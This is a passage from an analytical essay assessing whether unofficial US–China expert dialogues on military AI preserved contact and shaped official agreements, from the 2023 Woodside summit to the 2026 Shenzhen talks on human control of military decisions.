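Supporters of the unofficial talks can fairly reply that reading out a prepared statement in a large hall is not a conversation. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that unofficial meetings exist for "open and candid discussions" that governments may be unable to have. As a small example of what such meetings can uncover, he said the Americans used the word "system" where the Chinese used a word translated as "platform", and the two sides misunderstood each other until they put their definitions in writing. Nobody at the Security Council meeting had a chance to notice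 a problem like that.

The reply is weaker against the Geneva weapons talks, where delegates revised a text together and consulted informally. But those talks were about which weapons the law should restrict, and Boulanin notes that strategic stability does not fit squarely within the talks' mandate. In their exercises, the scholars examined how an AI error in one country's weapon could escalate a crisis with the other. No official meeting between August 2022 and November 2023 is known to have covered that risk.

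Supporters can also reasonably argue that an unofficial channel matters more when there is no official one, but this changes the claim. If the PLA would not discuss AI with the Pentagon, unofficial talks were valuable for opening a contact that the governments lacked, rather than for preserving one that Beijing had cut.

Whether unofficial talks were the "main link" therefore depends on which contacts count. If only bilateral contacts do, unofficial talks as a group were the main link and, as far as is publicly known, almost the only one until the November 2023 summit.

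If all contact counts, the UN was the main link between the two countries on military AI. Its expert group on autonomous weapons alone met for ten days in 2023, with delegates who spoke for their governments, while the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held at most two full rounds during the entire freeze. By this measure, the unofficial talks only supplemented the UN meetings. The case that they kept contact alive is strongest on one topic, the risk that an AI failure would start or worsen a US–China crisis.

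## Whether the unofficial talks shaped the official ones

Unofficial talks may have helped to create official contact on military AI, even if they did not preserve any. Participants say the talks helped prepare for some of the steps the two governments have taken since November 2023. As far as is known, no official outside the talks has confirmed this.

| Date | Place | Official step | Result on military AI |
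|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside | Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI risks | None in the White House readout |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | First official AI talks | None announced |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi made a statement on nuclear weapons | Humans should control the decision to use them |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue | None announced |
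| 20 September 2026 | New York | Trade negotiators discussed AI | None announced |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | The governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | None announced |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi discussed AI | Humans should be involved in military decisions, according to the US |

### The 2023 summit

An anonymous participant in the May 2024 meeting in Thailand, part of Shanahan's series, made the most direct claim of influence, telling DefenseScoop that without unofficial (Track II) talks AI "probably wouldn't have been one of the seven things" the leaders produced at their 2023 summit. The participant argued that because the subject is complicated, officials on both sides had to get comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders.

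The Brookings–Tsinghua teams met in Milan less than seven weeks before the presidents' summit, so the timing is consistent with the unofficial talks having had an influence, but AI could have reached the leaders' agenda in other ways. Dong Ting recalled at the 2025 Brookings webinar that AI was already a buzzword in international security by September 2023. The UN Security Council had discussed it that July, and both governments attended the Bletchley summit two weeks before the presidents met. The Pentagon had asked the PLA to discuss military AI even before the freeze, so American officials did not need scholars to suggest the topic.

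If unofficial talks made a difference in 2023, they more likely did so in Beijing. The organisers' summary reports let Chinese officials learn what the experts had discussed, but no Chinese official is known to have said that they mattered. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave an outsider's account in the Los Angeles Times's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). He thought that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were convinced that AI required some cooperation and had authorised the talks for that reason, though with much less urgency than the Americans felt. The article does not quote him on what had convinced them.

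The American team's Pentagon briefings around the Thailand meeting are only limited evidence that the unofficial talks shaped the official ones. They confirm that the team had access to the policy and emerging technology offices, but they came six months after the summit and so could not have shaped its agenda. Officials can also influence experts in such briefings. Experts who know what the Pentagon wants may take its proposals to their Chinese counterparts, and a later official agreement would then resemble the unofficial one because both started as US policy.

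### The talks in Geneva

The Geneva meeting went poorly, which suggests that unofficial talks had not prepared the two governments well. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls. Sullivan said this was because Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap".

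*China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that the meeting produced no joint statement or concrete decisions, but that the Chinese side proposed joint research projects. Each government published its own summary. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, although both called the talks constructive, according to Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024).

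Ryan Hass was blunter in the 2026 Brookings podcast, calling the meeting "shambolic". He said it lacked diplomatic preparation and that the two sides came with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. More than four years of unofficial talks had not prevented this. Hass wasn't criticising those talks, though. He proposed that the governments agree on an agenda beforehand, which scholars cannot do for them.

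The Geneva talks dealt with AI risks in general, while the scholars had concentrated on military uses. The people who most needed the scholars' work may not have attended. No PLA officer is known to have been there. The American delegates included Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, and China's summary came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. China-US Focus suggested that later rounds might include the defence departments, which implies that they had little or no part in this one. If the PLA was absent, the talks did not end the PLA's refusal to discuss AI with the Pentagon.

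### The nuclear statement

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Colin Kahl told the Brookings webinar that the dialogue had already identified this as an area of agreement. He said he and his colleagues were "proud" the presidents had endorsed it, but he did not claim that the dialogue had led them to do so. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the series, went further and said that the progress on human control "came from the publication of a common glossary".

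Kahl's account fits the order of events, because Kahl and Hass published the principle before the Geneva talks. Forrest's account is harder to believe, because the glossaries appeared less than three months before the Lima meeting, and CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes the statement as the result of "a year of grinding diplomacy". Remler, who co-wrote that commentary with Jacob Stokes, was in a position to know.

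A year before Lima, the South China Morning Post reported that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command. In March 2021, the US national commission on AI had recommended that the government affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from China and Russia. Kahl ran Pentagon policy until the summer of 2023, so he may have brought an existing American position to the dialogue rather than adopted it there.

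The dialogue may still plausibly have helped by showing Washington that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle, but officials still had to spend months negotiating it. Neither Sullivan, in his quoted remarks, nor Stokes and Remler mention unofficial talks. That is weak evidence against the dialogue's influence, because officials tend to remember their own work best, but it means the only testimony for that influence comes from the dialogue's participants.

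The statement is also narrower than some accounts suggest. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, while CNAS says only that humans must make the final decision. Kahl's wording supports the narrower reading. Under that reading, a country could use AI to interpret early warning data as long as a person ordered the launch. The statement therefore does not rule out the accident Gregory Allen feared, in which leaders believe a faulty warning that they are under attack.

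Experts have since proposed ways to fill in the detail. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants more specific controls. He would also extend the principle to other nuclear powers. Stokes and Remler want working-level experts from the two governments to decide what human control requires in practice. Unofficial talks could help, since the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have worked through scenarios combining AI and nuclear weapons. However, neither government is known to have adopted anything so detailed.

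### Ideas that governments can disown

Hass told R. David Edelman in the Brookings podcast that he had heard scepticism about unofficial talks inside and outside government. Edelman conceded that official (Track I) talks will always have at least as much access, but he defended the unofficial ones as a source of better ideas that governments can disown. He compared them to a UN expert group on cybersecurity he had taken part in.

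This is a reasonable defence, but it makes influence very hard to check, because a government that values deniability is unlikely to say where it found an idea. Better evidence would be an official text that contained something distinctive from the unofficial work, such as one of its definitions. General principles like human control are too common to show influence.

No such borrowing is known. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li, points out that there is no channel for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of the US standards agency. Li thinks the Americans in unofficial talks and the experts who brief Congress belong to largely separate professional circles. Chinese research institutions are closer to the state, which gives them more influence at home but makes foreign partners doubt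 their independence. Li's description of Washington doesn't fit Kahl, however.

### The gap in official AI talks

The period after Lima is a second test of whether the unofficial talks shaped the official ones. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the AI dialogue but found little interest. China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. CNAS reports that the leaders did not discuss it in depth and that no talks had followed by May 2026.

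The Brookings–Tsinghua rounds continued in 2025, but the governments did not resume official talks. The change of administration may have weakened the rounds' influence in Washington, because informal briefings depend on knowing the people in office, and many of the former officials' colleagues had presumably left.

In an August 2026 essay for Foreign Policy, which CISS republished, Xiao Qian wrote that unofficial dialogues were already discussing many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles were "less technical than political". She also warned that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet. If politics was the main obstacle, more expert work could not have ended the gap by itself.

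### The return to official talks in 2026

The Los Angeles Times attributes the change to Mythos, a model from Anthropic with an unusual ability to break into computer systems. The model alarmed both governments, and officials said they had quietly explored reviving the talks before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents agreed there to set up an official AI dialogue.

Chinese experts who pressed for official talks may have made Beijing more willing to agree to them. aisafetychina reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for official talks to resume. Fu Ying, who had helped launch the Brookings–Tsinghua series, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. But the larger change was in Washington. Sullivan said in May that it had happened "in the past few weeks", long after the unofficial talks began.

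US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks, but it took four months, and trade negotiators began it. Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer during economic talks in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

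Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced the channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for another AI exchange in November. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these together but puts a planned memorandum on military crisis communication in a separate paragraph. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) also treats the AI channel and the memorandum as separate measures. The governments therefore still kept AI apart from their military talks, even though a Pentagon official had said in July that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, Stars and Stripes).

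The incident channel resembles several expert proposals. Xiao had recommended one in May and again in August. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose procedures for notification and for joint review after an incident, modelled partly on the maritime talks that Beijing suspended in 2022. They also propose using existing defence channels to discuss military AI. But the governments had similar ideas of their own. Xi had seemed in 2023 to want an emergency line for AI, and a senior US official told reporters on the Sunday before the May 2026 summit that the White House wanted a communication channel.

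A closer match appears in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on what the November exchange might cover. Its author, who had spoken to core participants in unofficial talks and to people connected with the Chinese negotiators, expected officials to first agree on what counts as a major AI risk, then set rules for reporting incidents. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had also started with definitions, and had worked on terms for AI risks in February 2025, but the commentary does not credit them with the official agenda. Officials would have to define an incident before they could require anyone to report it, so they could easily have arrived at the same starting point themselves.

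It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as scheduled for that month, and neither government is known to have announced that it happened.

### The reported agreement in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement as applying to any "major military operation". Unlike the first description, the second might not cover a single drone choosing its target.

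Neither government is known to have put the agreement in writing. In its headline on the meeting, Caixin described Xi's position as keeping AI always under human control, a phrase he had already used in a July speech. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The two countries' experts still define autonomous weapons very differently, so both governments could endorse human involvement but mean different things by it.

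The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed by 2024 that humans should oversee AI-enabled weapons, and their organisers could cite Shenzhen as evidence of their influence, as they had cited Lima. But Chinese and American diplomats had both called for human control of military AI at the Security Council in July 2023. Stokes and Remler had also urged Trump in May 2026 to extend the talks with China from nuclear to conventional weapons. No known government statement or press report credits unofficial talks with any of the 2026 agreements.
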